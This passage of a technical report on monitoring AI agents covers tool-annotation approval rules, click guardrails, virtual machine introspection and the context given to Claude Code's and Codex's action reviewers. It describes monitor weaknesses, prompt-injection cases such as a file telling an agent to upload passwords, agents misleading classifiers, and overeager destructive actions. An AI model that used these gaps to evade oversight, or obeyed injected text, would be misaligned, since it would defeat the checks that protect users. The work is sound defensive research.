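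Codex does use tool annotations. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool with a destructive annotation always requires approval, even if it also has a read-only one. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the full rule in the source code of the command-line version. By default, Codex asks the user about a call unless the annotations mark the tool as read-only and not destructive, or as non-destructive and confined to a closed domain.

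This rule handles missing and contradictory annotations well. It prompts the user when a tool has no annotations, or when some annotations indicate risk and others indicate safety. But if all the annotations indicate that the tool is safe, the user gets no prompt. A wrong "read-only" label is therefore more harmful than a wrong "destructive" label, because it removes the check altogether instead of wasting a few seconds of the user's time.

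The same labels determine which tool calls reach Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that can stand in for the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer evaluates only requests that would otherwise pause for a person. If a destructive tool has labels that make it look safe and no other rule requires approval, the call never reaches the reviewer.

Most other software ignores the annotation that marks a tool as destructive. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source programs and toolkits that connect models to tool servers. In 39 of them, the annotation changed nothing, and 32 had no approval step in a default setup.

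Many servers don't supply labels anyway. In Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 tools, 26.0% had no annotations. That share rises to 47.2% without one publisher that uses a uniform template and accounts for 45% of the tools. Only 3.1% of all tools were labeled destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools lacked annotations, and that servers annotated either all of their tools or none.

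Cautious defaults would still help a great deal. Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with each of the 41 programs and estimated that in 74.9% of the pairs, a call would run without any enforced approval. If every program asked the user unless the labels marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive, the figure would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that carry those labels, and their share rises to at least 10.6% when tools missed by the researchers' automated search are included. Users would also get many more unnecessary prompts. Among tools that look destructive but aren't, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%. Claude Code's users already accept the great majority of prompts, so they may not read the extra ones carefully.

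A tool call can also contain something that looks like consent. Some tools delete only if the call includes an argument such as `confirm=true`, but the model fills in the arguments. When Yao and colleagues asked agents running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to delete a note through such a tool, the model set the argument on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without asking the user. This did no harm because the user had requested the deletion, but `confirm=true` in a monitor's record doesn't prove that a person confirmed anything.

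Even honest annotations describe the tool, not the particular call. A file-deletion tool is marked destructive whether it deletes a stray log or a thesis. The maintainers add that the risk of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can do in that session, such as sending data out. They recommend relying on sandboxes and network controls for hard guarantees. Effect contracts, which set rules limiting what a tool may read, change or send, are another way to get such guarantees.

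### What a click refers to

Some agents operate a computer the way a person does. The harness takes a screenshot, the model picks a point on it, and the harness sends a mouse click to that point. The serialized action may read `click(450,320)`. Depending on what is on the screen, that click could dismiss a notification or reset an administrator's password.

Giving the monitor the screenshot solves this problem if the screenshot shows what is really under the pointer and somebody checks. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways the agent can be wrong about its target. The model may misread the image and aim at the wrong element, compromised software may have altered the image before it reached the model, or the screen may have changed since the harness took the screenshot.

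The agent's own explanation doesn't reveal any of these errors, because "Click the Back button" is a sensible plan whichever coordinates follow it. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a critic model to check the coordinates directly. Their system draws a red X on the current screenshot at the proposed point, and the critic identifies the element under it before judging the action. They hid the agent's stated intention in 30% of the training examples so that the critic couldn't simply rely on it.

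The critic also predicts what the click will change and keeps a summary of progress. With all of this, the average task completion rate across web, phone and desktop rose from 41.4% to 50.4% for an agent running Gemini-3-Flash, and from 31.0% to 38.3% for one running Qwen3-VL-32B. Catching misplaced clicks should also help safety, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that.

### Checking the target independently

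Liu, He and colleagues built a guardrail for safety specifically, and it runs outside the agent. It intercepts each click along with the screenshot and the model's written reasoning, and checks them separately:

- **Image check.** It cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click and finds the most similar picture in two reference sets, one of permitted controls and one of restricted controls.
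- **Text check.** It compares the model's reasoning with examples of permitted and forbidden intentions in the same way.

In the basic design, the guardrail blocks the click if either check finds a restricted match. Together, the checks take about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, which is negligible next to the time the agent's model takes to run.

The largest test used 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, with one correct click and three simulated misclicks per screenshot. In the best configuration, the guardrail missed 12.6% of the misclicks and blocked 11.2% of the correct clicks. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.915, but F1 depends on the share of misclicks, which was 75% in this test. If an agent misclicked only 5% of the time, 1,000 clicks would include 50 misclicks. At the same error rates, the guardrail would block about 44 of them and about 106 correct clicks,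 so about 70% of its blocks would be mistakes.

Neither check is sufficient alone. In 20 constructed scenarios with plain grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the image check caught none of the dangerous clicks, because the buttons looked the same in the harmless cases. The text check caught all of them, but this result may overstate its reliability, because the reasoning in the dangerous cases was as explicit as "sending stolen API keys". If a malicious web page misleads an agent, the agent may describe its action as routine, and then both checks would let it through.

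The error bound from the previous section also appeared in a smaller test of 13 scenarios. The guardrail blocked all 7 harmful actions, but also 2 of the 6 safe ones (an ordinary "Send" and a move to the trash that the user had requested). Liu, He and colleagues call these two mistakes irreducible at the level of the click, because the button looks the same in harmful and harmless use. The guardrail would need the user's request or the contents of the email to tell the cases apart.

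The guardrail also doesn't check text that the agent types, so it can't stop a harmful message. It evaluates each click separately, so it can't detect a series of clicks that are harmless individually but harmful together. It recognizes only the kinds of control and intention that its reference sets cover. Because it examines a screenshot, it doesn't account for changes to the screen after the screenshot was taken.

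### When the screen has changed

A model needs time to interpret a screenshot. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a gap of more than three seconds between screenshot and click, long enough for a dialog to open over the target. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use problem, like the file that a developer saves just before a reset. The paper's defence takes a second screenshot immediately before the click and stops if something relevant has changed. Deciding which changes are relevant is hard because clocks and cursors change the screen constantly, so the defence combines three comparisons that each miss different kinds of change.

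*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system that lets an agent act through the computer's accessibility interface as well as through code and mouse clicks. This interface, which exists mainly for screen readers and similar aids, exposes buttons and fields as named objects, so the agent can press the button called "Export" instead of a point on the screen. A record of that action gives a monitor much more information than coordinates do. Not every application supports this, though, and drawings or custom controls may have no accessible objects.

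A *target guard* looks up a named object again before the system acts on it. If the object has vanished, been replaced or become ambiguous in identity, the system sends no input and does not substitute another object with a similar name. Before a mouse click, a *layout guard* compares the current arrangement of windows with the arrangement when the last screenshot was taken. If they differ, the system withholds the click and any later actions in the same batch, then returns a new screenshot so the model can choose again.

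| Check before the action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Compare all pixels | Small animations can set off false alarms |
| Compare pixels around the target | Misses overlays elsewhere on the screen |
| Compare the list of windows | Misses windows that already existed but were hidden |
| Layout guard | Misses changes inside a window |
| Target guard | Works only for objects that the application exposes |

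In tests with GPT-5.4 on 361 desktop tasks, each run three times, 88 of 10,783 calls to the desktop tools (about 0.8%) ended in a "stale" error. So out-of-date actions are uncommon but not extremely rare, at least when nobody is causing them on purpose. Wang and colleagues didn't run the system without its guards, so nobody knows how many of the 88 calls would have done damage without them, or how much of the system's advantage over a rival interface (65.6% against 62.3% on these tasks) comes from the guards.

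The system also reports what changed after an action, such as a checkbox going from unchecked to checked, and marks the effect as unknown if it can't determine it. This helps later review because a log entry for a successful click usually confirms only that the system delivered the input.

Changes inside a window remain hard to detect, and web pages change constantly. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of agents that use browsers, describes pages on which the button stays in place while the data around it changes. Suppose an agent with a budget of €50 finds a train ticket for €40, and the price refreshes to €90 while the model is deciding. The click lands on the right button in the right window, so the layout guard doesn't block it. A pixel comparison would detect the change only if it covered the price. Even if a monitor rereads the price just before the click, the price could change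 in the brief interval between the two. The ticket site could solve this by refusing any order whose price differs from the one the agent read, but the monitor's owner usually can't change the site.

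## What did research on virtual machines learn about reconstructing meaning from outside?

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. The program that runs it is the *hypervisor*, and the operating system inside it is the *guest*. For more than twenty years, security researchers have tried to work out what a guest is doing by inspecting it from the hypervisor, a technique called virtual machine introspection (VMI). The hypervisor can read every byte of the guest's memory, but nothing in that memory marks which bytes represent a process, a file name or a password.

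### Why the monitor moved outside

Security software usually runs on the machine it protects, so it can easily query the operating system for a list of running programs. But an intruder who controls the operating system can switch off the security software or feed it false information. Jiang, Wang and Xu (2007), in *Stealthy Malware Detection Through VMM-Based "Out-of-the-Box" Semantic View Reconstruction*, mention a variant of the Agobot malware that contained code for removing more than 105 antivirus processes.

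*A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring* (Bauman, Ayoade and Lin, 2015) models a monitor as a function M(S, P) that takes the system's state S and a policy P and returns true or false. An intruder on the same machine as the monitor can falsify the state, edit the policy or disable M.

A monitor that only inspects network traffic is much harder to attack from the machine, but it gets little information about what happens inside. Garfinkel and Rosenblum, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), proposed the hypervisor as a better position. Their design relies on three properties:

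- **Isolation:** software in the guest can't change the monitor, even if an intruder controls the whole guest.
- **Inspection:** the monitor can read all of the guest's memory, processor registers and device state.
- **Interposition:** the hypervisor can intercept some of the guest's operations, such as an attempt to change a network card's settings, and stop them.

The hypervisor can also suspend the guest if the monitor crashes, so that nothing happens unwatched in the meantime.

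In Bauman and colleagues' terms, the move protects M and P but only partly protects S, because the intruder still controls the memory from which the monitor must reconstruct the state.

All of this depends on the hypervisor being hard to break into. *SoK* (2014), a survey of the field by Jain, Baig and colleagues, compares the Xen hypervisor, which has 0.5 million lines of code, with the Linux kernel, which has 12 million. From 2006 to early 2014, people reported 24 vulnerabilities in Xen and 903 in Linux. The ratio probably exaggerates the difference in safety, because Linux had far more users looking for bugs. Still, a smaller program with a narrower interface is easier to secure.

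Once a monitor is moved outside the virtual machine, it can no longer query the guest's operating system. Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Full Virtual Machine State Reconstruction for Security Applications* (2013), illustrates the problem with a block of raw guest memory. The block begins with four zero bytes, which mean that a kernel module (a piece of code loaded into the kernel) is active. Elsewhere in the block, four zero bytes mean the number 0, or that a function is absent. The bytes `6c 6f 6f 70` are the module's name, "loop". A monitor can't determine any of this from the bytes alone. It needs a description of how the guest's kernel arranges its data.

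### Rebuilding a process list

The standard exercise in VMI is to list the guest's running processes. On Linux, the kernel keeps a record of each process, called a process descriptor, and links the descriptors in a circle. Each one contains the memory address of the next. Jiang and colleagues describe how to follow this circle from outside on a 32-bit system. With invented numbers, the steps are:

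1. **Find a known starting point.** A file that comes with the kernel lists the addresses of its important variables, or *symbols*. Suppose it places the first process descriptor at address `0xC0300000`.
2. **Convert the address.** In these versions of Linux, the kernel's addresses start at `0xC0000000`, which corresponds to the first byte of physical memory. Subtracting gives `0x300000`, so the descriptor starts 3,145,728 bytes into the guest's memory.
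3. **Apply the layout.** Suppose the kernel's source code shows that the link to the next process is 80 bytes into a descriptor and the process number is 120 bytes in. The monitor reads the process number from there, and can read the owner and other details in the same way.
4. **Follow the link.** The link leads to the matching field in the next descriptor, so the monitor subtracts 80 bytes to find where that descriptor starts. It then repeats step 3 until it is back at the first process.

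Reading a program's own memory takes more work, because each process has private addresses. The monitor has to look them up in that process's page tables, which record where each piece of its memory is stored.

Every step depends on having the right layout. If an update moves the process number by four bytes, the monitor will still read from the old position and get the wrong number. According to Jain and colleagues, a process descriptor in one version of Linux had more than 50 fields, a new kernel version came out every two or three months, and even a different compiler could rearrange the fields.

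The monitor may also read the list while the kernel is changing it, when some links are temporarily inconsistent. Pausing the guest stops the memory from changing, but the pause may come in the middle of an update. Some tools therefore raise an alarm only if they find the same inconsistency repeatedly, which gives an intruder time to repair it.

### Knowledge written by hand

To read memory in their prototype, Livewire, Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted `crash`, a program for examining a Linux kernel's memory after a failure. `crash` gets the layouts of the kernel's data structures from debugging information in the kernel file. This let them write policies about processes and network connections instead of bytes. Most of the policy modules that ran periodically took fewer than 50 lines of Python.

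The modules included a scanner for known malicious code, a check on whether running programs had changed in memory, and a rule that made sensitive parts of the kernel read-only. Garfinkel and Rosenblum tried them on publicly available attack tools, including *rootkits*, which hide an intruder's presence. At least one module detected or blocked each of the eight attacks in their results table. The read-only rule stopped three kernel backdoors from installing. Eight selected attacks are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the approach worked on real malware.

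Some early problems came from moving the monitor outside the virtual machine. The word "adore" is a good sign of the rootkit of that name when a scanner searches a few system files, but it caused false alarms when Livewire searched all of memory.

Livewire's main weakness was its reliance on knowledge of the kernel. Earlier tools checked the kernel's table of system calls for tampering, so attackers made the kernel use a different table. The tools kept checking the original, which was intact but no longer in use. Livewire blocked the obvious forms of this attack by locking the memory and registers involved, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledge that many other structures remained unprotected.

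### Comparing the inside with the outside

Livewire also had a "lie detector" module, which logged in to the guest and ran ordinary commands, such as `ps`, which lists processes. It then rebuilt the same information from the guest's memory and compared the two. If a process appeared in memory but not in the output of `ps`, something in the guest was hiding it. The comparison worked whether the intruder had altered the command, a shared library or the kernel.

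Jiang and colleagues developed the comparison further in VMwatcher, which rebuilds files as well as processes and works with four hypervisors and both Windows and Linux guests. In one test, a rootkit hid a file-transfer program from the Windows Task Manager, but the program appeared in VMwatcher's rebuilt list. In another, they ran the same antivirus product inside and outside a guest that contained two rootkits. The inside scan found only one, because the other was running and hiding its own files. The outside scan found both, so comparing the scans also revealed which rootkit was active.

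VMwatcher detected every rootkit in its tests, more than ten on Windows and about a dozen on Linux. It also ran 11 existing security products from outside the guest without modifying them. In the seven timed cases, scanning from outside was faster than scanning from inside, probably because the host had more memory and faster disk access.

VMwatcher took much longer to analyse a guest's memory without documentation of the guest system. With a list of symbols, it analysed a Linux guest's memory in half a second. Jiang and colleagues assumed that they had no symbols for Windows, so VMwatcher searched the entire memory of a Windows guest for byte patterns typical of process descriptors, which took about 80 seconds for one gigabyte. However, the slower search can find a descriptor that an intruder has unlinked from the kernel's process list.

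Comparing the two lists has two limits. The lists describe slightly different moments, so a process that starts in between could cause a false alarm, although Garfinkel and Rosenblum didn't encounter this in practice. Comparison also misses any process that both lists omit. Jiang and colleagues give the example of malware that replaces the kernel's scheduler, the part that decides which process runs next, and keeps hidden processes on a private list. VMwatcher could not find that list, but it could detect the change to the scheduler's code.

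### Generating the inspection program

Knowledge of the kernel's layout was slow to acquire and quickly went out of date. Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues (2011), in *Virtuoso*, tell of a security company that spent 60 hours working out how Windows Vista's new networking code was organized. A programmer inside the guest would not have needed to, since one standard function call returns a list of processes. The operating system already contains the code that reads its own data, and Virtuoso copies that code out:

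1. A programmer writes a short program that requests the information in the normal way, and runs it several times in a clean guest.
2. Virtuoso records every instruction that the processor executes, including those in the kernel.
3. It works backwards from the result to find the instructions that contributed to it, and discards the others.
4. It merges the runs and translates the remaining instructions into a program that runs outside the guest. This program reads the guest's memory, but any changes it makes go into a separate copy.

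Listing processes on Windows took 302,082 recorded operations, of which Virtuoso kept 75,141, or about a quarter.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues generated 17 programs for Windows, Linux and Haiku, a little-used system whose kernel none of them had studied. Sixteen worked. The program for reading the time on Haiku failed because Haiku calculates the time from a counter in the processor, which the saved memory didn't include.

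Virtuoso can only copy code it has observed running. If a list was never empty during the recordings, the generated program may not handle an empty list. To measure this problem, the researchers recorded the Windows process lister 24 times, built programs from random selections of up to 12 recordings, and tested them on the rest. Average success rates stayed between 60% and 90%, and rose with more recordings.

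A program built from a single recording, made just after the computer started, then worked on all 24 memory images in a new set. Windows doesn't work out a process's name until a program first requests it. The early recording included the code that works out the name, while later ones only read the stored name. So the timing of a recording can matter more than the number of recordings, although it is hard to know that in advance.

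### Running the original code on another machine's data

Fu and Lin's *Space Traveling across VM* (2012) avoids the problem of unrecorded code by keeping all the code. Its system, VMST, runs an ordinary command such as `ps` in a trusted virtual machine that has a clean copy of the guest's operating system. When the command's system calls read kernel data, VMST supplies the data from the untrusted guest instead, so the command reports on the guest.

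VMST can't redirect everything. A small program that prints its own process number makes 27 system calls. One of them gets the number, and most of the others load libraries and prepare memory. The trusted kernel would crash if VMST redirected the data that kernel needs for its own operation, such as the stack that records where each function should return. VMST therefore tracks when the processor is handling a relevant system call and which data is safe to redirect, and it turns redirection off during interruptions.

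Fu and Lin tested VMST on 15 standard commands. Seven gave exactly the same output as inside the guest, and the other eight differed only because of timing. For example, `ps` normally lists itself, but it wasn't running in the guest when they saved the memory. VMST worked on 20 versions of the Linux kernel, 14 of them without changes and the other six after they added 53 lines of code. The commands had an average overhead of 9.3 times their normal running time, which is acceptable for an occasional check but not for continuous monitoring.

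VMST could not find everything that rootkits hid. The clean kernel's code follows the same lists as the guest's kernel, so it also misses anything that an intruder has unlinked from them. To find hidden processes, Fu and Lin wrote an extra program that compares the main process list with the queue of processes waiting for the processor. The program finds a hidden process only if that process is in the queue when it runs. For two of the nine rootkits they tested, they couldn't find the hidden kernel modules by following lists.

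### Three sources of knowledge

Schneider's thesis contains a formal model of VMI, which he developed with Jonas Pfoh. The model has two sets of raw states, S<sub>int</sub> for what is visible to the guest and S<sub>ext</sub> for what is visible to the hypervisor. Each state is a string of bits. A *view* is a concise representation of some or all of a state, in which the meaning of every bit is known. It can be as small as one number, such as how many processes the administrator is running. (This is a narrower use of the word than "the monitor's view" of an agent, which includes anything the monitor receives, whether or not it can interpret it.)

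Four functions turn states into verdicts:

- **Internal view generation:** f<sub>λ,μ</sub>: S<sub>int</sub> → V<sub>int</sub>
- **External view generation:** g<sub>λ,μ</sub>: S<sub>ext</sub> → V<sub>ext</sub>
- **Aggregation:** a: V<sub>int</sub> × V<sub>ext</sub> × P → P
- **Classification:** d: P → C

V<sub>int</sub> and V<sub>ext</sub> are the sets of possible views from inside and outside the virtual machine. A function's subscripts show what knowledge it uses, where λ describes the virtual hardware and μ describes the guest's software. P here is the set of *profiles*, which combine successive views, and C is the set of labels, such as "compromised" and "not compromised". Profiles are necessary because some misbehaviour shows only over time. For example, each view may show a process opening one network connection, which looks harmless, while the profile shows that it has opened hundreds.

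The semantic gap lies entirely in the functions f and g. Schneider identifies three patterns for bridging it, which differ in where the interpretation takes place and where the knowledge comes from:

| Pattern | Where the view is made | Source of knowledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-band delivery (f<sub>μ</sub>) | Inside the guest | The guest's own software | An intruder in the guest can falsify the view |
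| Out-of-band delivery (g<sub>μ</sub>) | Outside | A description of the guest's software, supplied in advance | The description may not match the running software |
| Derivation (g<sub>λ</sub>) | Outside | The hardware specification | It yields little information |

Schneider points out that in-band delivery avoids the gap more than it bridges it, because the guest does the interpreting. The lie detector combines in-band and out-of-band delivery. An intruder can falsify the in-band report, but the resulting mismatch with the out-of-band view is evidence of the intrusion.

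The model also distinguishes *binding* from *non-binding* knowledge. A description of the guest's software is non-binding, because nothing forces the software to keep matching it. Knowledge of the hardware is binding, because even an intruder with full control of the guest can't change the virtual processor. For example, x86 processors have a register that holds the location of the current process's page tables. When its value changes, the hypervisor can tell that the guest has switched to another process's memory, whichever operating system the guest runs. But the register doesn't contain the process's name, owner or purpose. The pattern that relies on hardware knowledge is the hardest of the three to deceive, but it also provides the least information.

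### The weak gap and the strong gap

By 2014, researchers had many ways to produce inspection tools, but Jain and colleagues found that nearly all of them relied on the guest in some way. They therefore divided the semantic gap into two problems. The *weak semantic gap* is the engineering task of building tools that can interpret a guest's memory, which they consider largely solved. The *strong semantic gap* is the task of doing so when the guest's operating system is untrusted and may mislead the monitor, which they consider unsolved.

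The trust came back in because knowledge of the kernel has to come from somewhere:

| Method | What it has to trust |
|---|---|
| Layouts written by an expert | The guest runs the known version of the kernel and isn't actively malicious |
| Layouts learned from source code or trial runs | The guest behaves the same way under monitoring as in training |
| Monitoring code placed inside the guest | The guest runs the code and gives it accurate information |
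| Tools run in a second virtual machine, as in Virtuoso and VMST | The clean copy behaves identically to the monitored guest |

These assumptions are often reasonable, because most companies have a clean copy of the operating system they use and most intruders don't rewrite the kernel. But researchers originally moved the monitor outside because an intruder might control the operating system, and Jain and colleagues point out that many of the tools make assumptions that contradict this. They also criticize papers for not stating their trust assumptions, which makes it easy to mistake a solution to the weak problem for a solution to the strong one.

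Some attacks exploit the monitor's assumptions about how the kernel lays out its data. For example, an intruder can change the kernel so that two fields in a structure swap places. The guest keeps working, but a monitor that relies on the old layout misreads both fields. Most tools prevent this by having the hypervisor block changes to the kernel's code. This only helps if the original code was trustworthy and an administrator can tell which additional modules are safe to load.

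Periodic scans can also miss attacks that happen between them. Jain and colleagues cite a system that scanned the guest's memory in 50 milliseconds and kept its overhead to 1% by scanning every five seconds. A malicious process that started at a random moment and ran for one second would overlap with a scan only about one time in five. An intruder who could predict the scans would be even harder to catch, because they could remove the evidence before each one. Scanning constantly would solve this but add much more overhead. In Jain and colleagues' survey, every system that prevented attacks, instead of detecting them afterwards, intercepted changes to memory as they happened.

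Some facts don't appear in any single snapshot. For example, a malicious kernel module could copy a program's data straight into the queue of outgoing network packets. In that queue, the kernel no longer records which process or connection a packet belongs to, so a snapshot would contain the packet but not its origin.

The survey also suggests ways to reduce trust in the guest. One is *paraverification*, from a system called InkTag, in which the guest must supply evidence for what it does that the hypervisor can check without trusting the guest. For instance, when a program asks for a file to be loaded into memory, the hypervisor compares the loaded contents with stored hashes (short fingerprints of the file). The survey also suggests looking for contradictions in the guest's behaviour over its whole life, not only between training and monitoring.

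Machine learning alone doesn't remove the problem of trust. A classifier trained on images of guest memory needs no handwritten layouts, but its training examples still have to resemble the guests it will monitor, and somebody has to label them correctly.

In a confidential virtual machine, which major cloud providers now offer, the processor encrypts the guest's memory so that the provider's hypervisor can't read it. This protects customers from the provider, but it also prevents ordinary VMI, which depends on reading that memory from outside. The monitor then has to run inside the encrypted machine or receive reports from it. Some processors let a monitor run there with higher privileges than the guest's kernel, which restores some isolation.

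### What carries over to agents

Monitoring AI agents involves the same trade-off between isolation and visibility. A monitor in the kernel or at a gateway gets less context than one inside the harness, but it is harder for the agent to reach. An agent that can edit the harness's files may also be able to change a monitor inside the harness.

The trade-off is milder for agents, because the harness can send a copy of the conversation to a monitor on another machine, which protects the monitor and its policy from the agent. The conversation can still be inaccurate or incomplete, just as the guest's memory was still untrustworthy after the monitor moved into the hypervisor. In Schneider's terms, sending the copy is still in-band delivery.

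Many of the records that agent monitors use, such as an agent's explanations or a server's descriptions of its tools, come from the parties they monitor. A monitor that relies on these records is like a virus scanner that gets its list of processes from an infected kernel.

The lie detector suggests that such records are more useful when compared with independent evidence. If an agent reports that it deleted only old build output, the monitor can check the report against a list of the deleted files. AgentSight makes a related comparison between an agent's exchanges with its model and events in the operating system. But mismatches are harder to interpret for agents than for virtual machines. When a running process is missing from `ps`, somebody has usually hidden it, whereas an agent's summary can be wrong because the model made a mistake.

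Out-of-band knowledge also goes out of date in both fields. A monitor that reads memory using an outdated layout fails in much the same way as one that relies on an outdated tool description. The mismatched parsers that Li found in coding agents are a similar problem. Fu and Lin addressed this by running the original kernel code instead of writing a second version, and the same principle would favour using the real shell's parser.

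A design can resemble a hypervisor without performing introspection. For example, a layer that intercepts an agent's tool calls and blocks some of them uses interposition. Such a layer can be very useful, but if it judges only the text of each call, it doesn't reconstruct any hidden state, so it doesn't narrow the semantic gap.

### Where the analogy fails

A hypervisor has nearly all of the guest's data but lacks its meaning, whereas an agent's monitor can often interpret a command but lacks facts about the files or servers involved. The methods for rebuilding kernel structures don't supply those facts. A hypervisor can also pause the guest while inspecting it, but an agent's monitor can't pause an outside service such as a ticket seller's website.

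Kernel data also has a fixed layout that the kernel depends on, which limits how far an intruder can falsify it. A hidden process, for example, must still appear in the scheduler's records to run. Some researchers have used this limit to build more reliable detectors. They changed the fields of kernel structures in a test machine and noted which values made it crash. An intruder can't use those values to disguise a structure without crashing the system, so a detector can safely assume that a structure in use won't contain them.

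A monitor can check some effects of an agent's actions without relying on the agent's report. For example, it can check whether a deleted file is gone from its folder. It can't check the agent's purpose in the same way, because no field at a known position holds the reason for a deletion, and nothing crashes if the stated reason is false.

A model's internal activations are the closest counterpart to guest memory. The company that runs the model can read them all, but nobody has a description of their layout comparable to a kernel's source code. Researchers can train classifiers to recognize particular patterns in them, as Fayyazi and colleagues did to predict violations. Such a classifier depends on correctly labelled examples and on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in use as it did when the researchers collected those examples. Many solutions to the weak semantic gap rely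 on the same assumption, and a model trying to mislead its monitor might violate it.

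## How much of the session should a model-based monitor be shown?

An agent's session usually contains a lot of evidence about what its next action will do. It also contains the agent's account of its work, and text that outsiders put on web pages and in files. A monitor that reads all of this is less likely to miss a fact it needs, but the agent or an outsider has more chances to mislead it. Anthropic and OpenAI handled this trade-off differently in their coding agents in the spring of 2026, and both have published error rates.

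### Two reviewers and what they receive

Claude Code and Codex can both replace the permission prompt with a model. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which Anthropic announced on March 24, 2026, according to dsebastien's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. Codex does it in Auto-review, which OpenAI released about a month later.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can check them in version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools, go to a classifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, the descriptions the agent attaches to its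 calls, and everything the tools returned.

Codex runs in a sandbox that, by default, lets the agent read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. The agent has to request permission for anything more, and Auto-review judges only those requests. According to OpenAI, the reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and outputs. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to gather missing context, but it rarely does.

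*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the sandbox and the reviewer divide the work, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. OpenAI's reviewer reads more of the session than Anthropic's classifier but judges only about one action in fourteen.

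| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible prose | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
| Extra facts about the environment | Git status before some destructive commands, since 2026 | Read-only checks, rarely |
| Actions that skip review | Read-only tools, edits in the project, calls that match narrow "allow" rules | Anything the sandbox and settings already permit |

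When the agent tidies a repository with `rm -r build *.log` in Claude Code, the shell command normally goes to the classifier. According to dsebastien's summary, the classifier by default blocks commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. But the agent's listing of the folder was a tool result, which the classifier isn't shown, so it may have no way to determine whether `build` was already there. Codex's reviewer could receive that listing, but the deletion runs without review because the folder is inside the sandbox.

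### Why leave evidence out

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might write that the user implicitly approved an action, or that a file definitely belongs to the agent. It doesn't have to be malicious, because a model that has misread the situation will often justify its mistake persuasively.

Tool results are a risk because they bring outsiders' text into the session. Suppose a file contains an instruction to upload the project's passwords to a website "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still flag the upload because the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent anywhere.

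In other cases the missing results matter. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the identifier in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out the results makes the classifier more resistant to prompt injection.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with more and less context. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and limits the influence of the agent's framing. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published the direction of these results but not their size. An ideal classifier could ignore any extra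 information that didn't help, so the fuller view must have hurt because of how this model used it. A different model might do better with the same transcript.

The agent still reads tool results, so Claude Code uses a separate probe to scan them for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning if it finds any. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe, steer the agent, and have the resulting tool call approved by a classifier that never receives the attacker's text.

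When an agent hands part of its task to a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the main agent requests looks fully authorized. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while the user's request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the results return to the main agent.

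OpenAI's Auto-review considers the user's intent, the environment and the likely impact of an action. Tool outputs are often the best evidence about the last two, which is a good reason to show them to the monitor. But Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), which describes the safety company's attempts to defeat Anthropic's classifier, lists how much context the monitor should see among the open design questions. Too little context leaves out important details, while too much adds cost, delay and opportunities for prompt injection. Models are also worse at judging very long inputs.

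In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) had models review batches of planned steps before an agent ran them. Judges that weren't shown the results of earlier steps rejected many sound plans, and supplying those results corrected much of the problem. Auto mode reviews calls one at a time, so the size of the effect may be different there.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tests AgentWatcher, a monitor that reasons about the outside text that influenced an action. When that text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and 4 of 24 authorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions, so it didn't separate unauthorized actions from authorized ones that outside text had also influenced. In a different test, AgentWatcher cut the success rate of attacks from 16% to 0%, but it also lowered the agent's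 score for useful work from 60% to 28%.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a middle course called SARA, in which only the user's request can authorize an action. SARA gives each tool output to a probe that isn't shown the user's goal, and checks whether the text alone would prompt a model to call a tool. If so, SARA records that output as the source of the suggested action and uses the record to review later actions, even several steps on.

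### Anthropic's March 2026 results

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reads the same input again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
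| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
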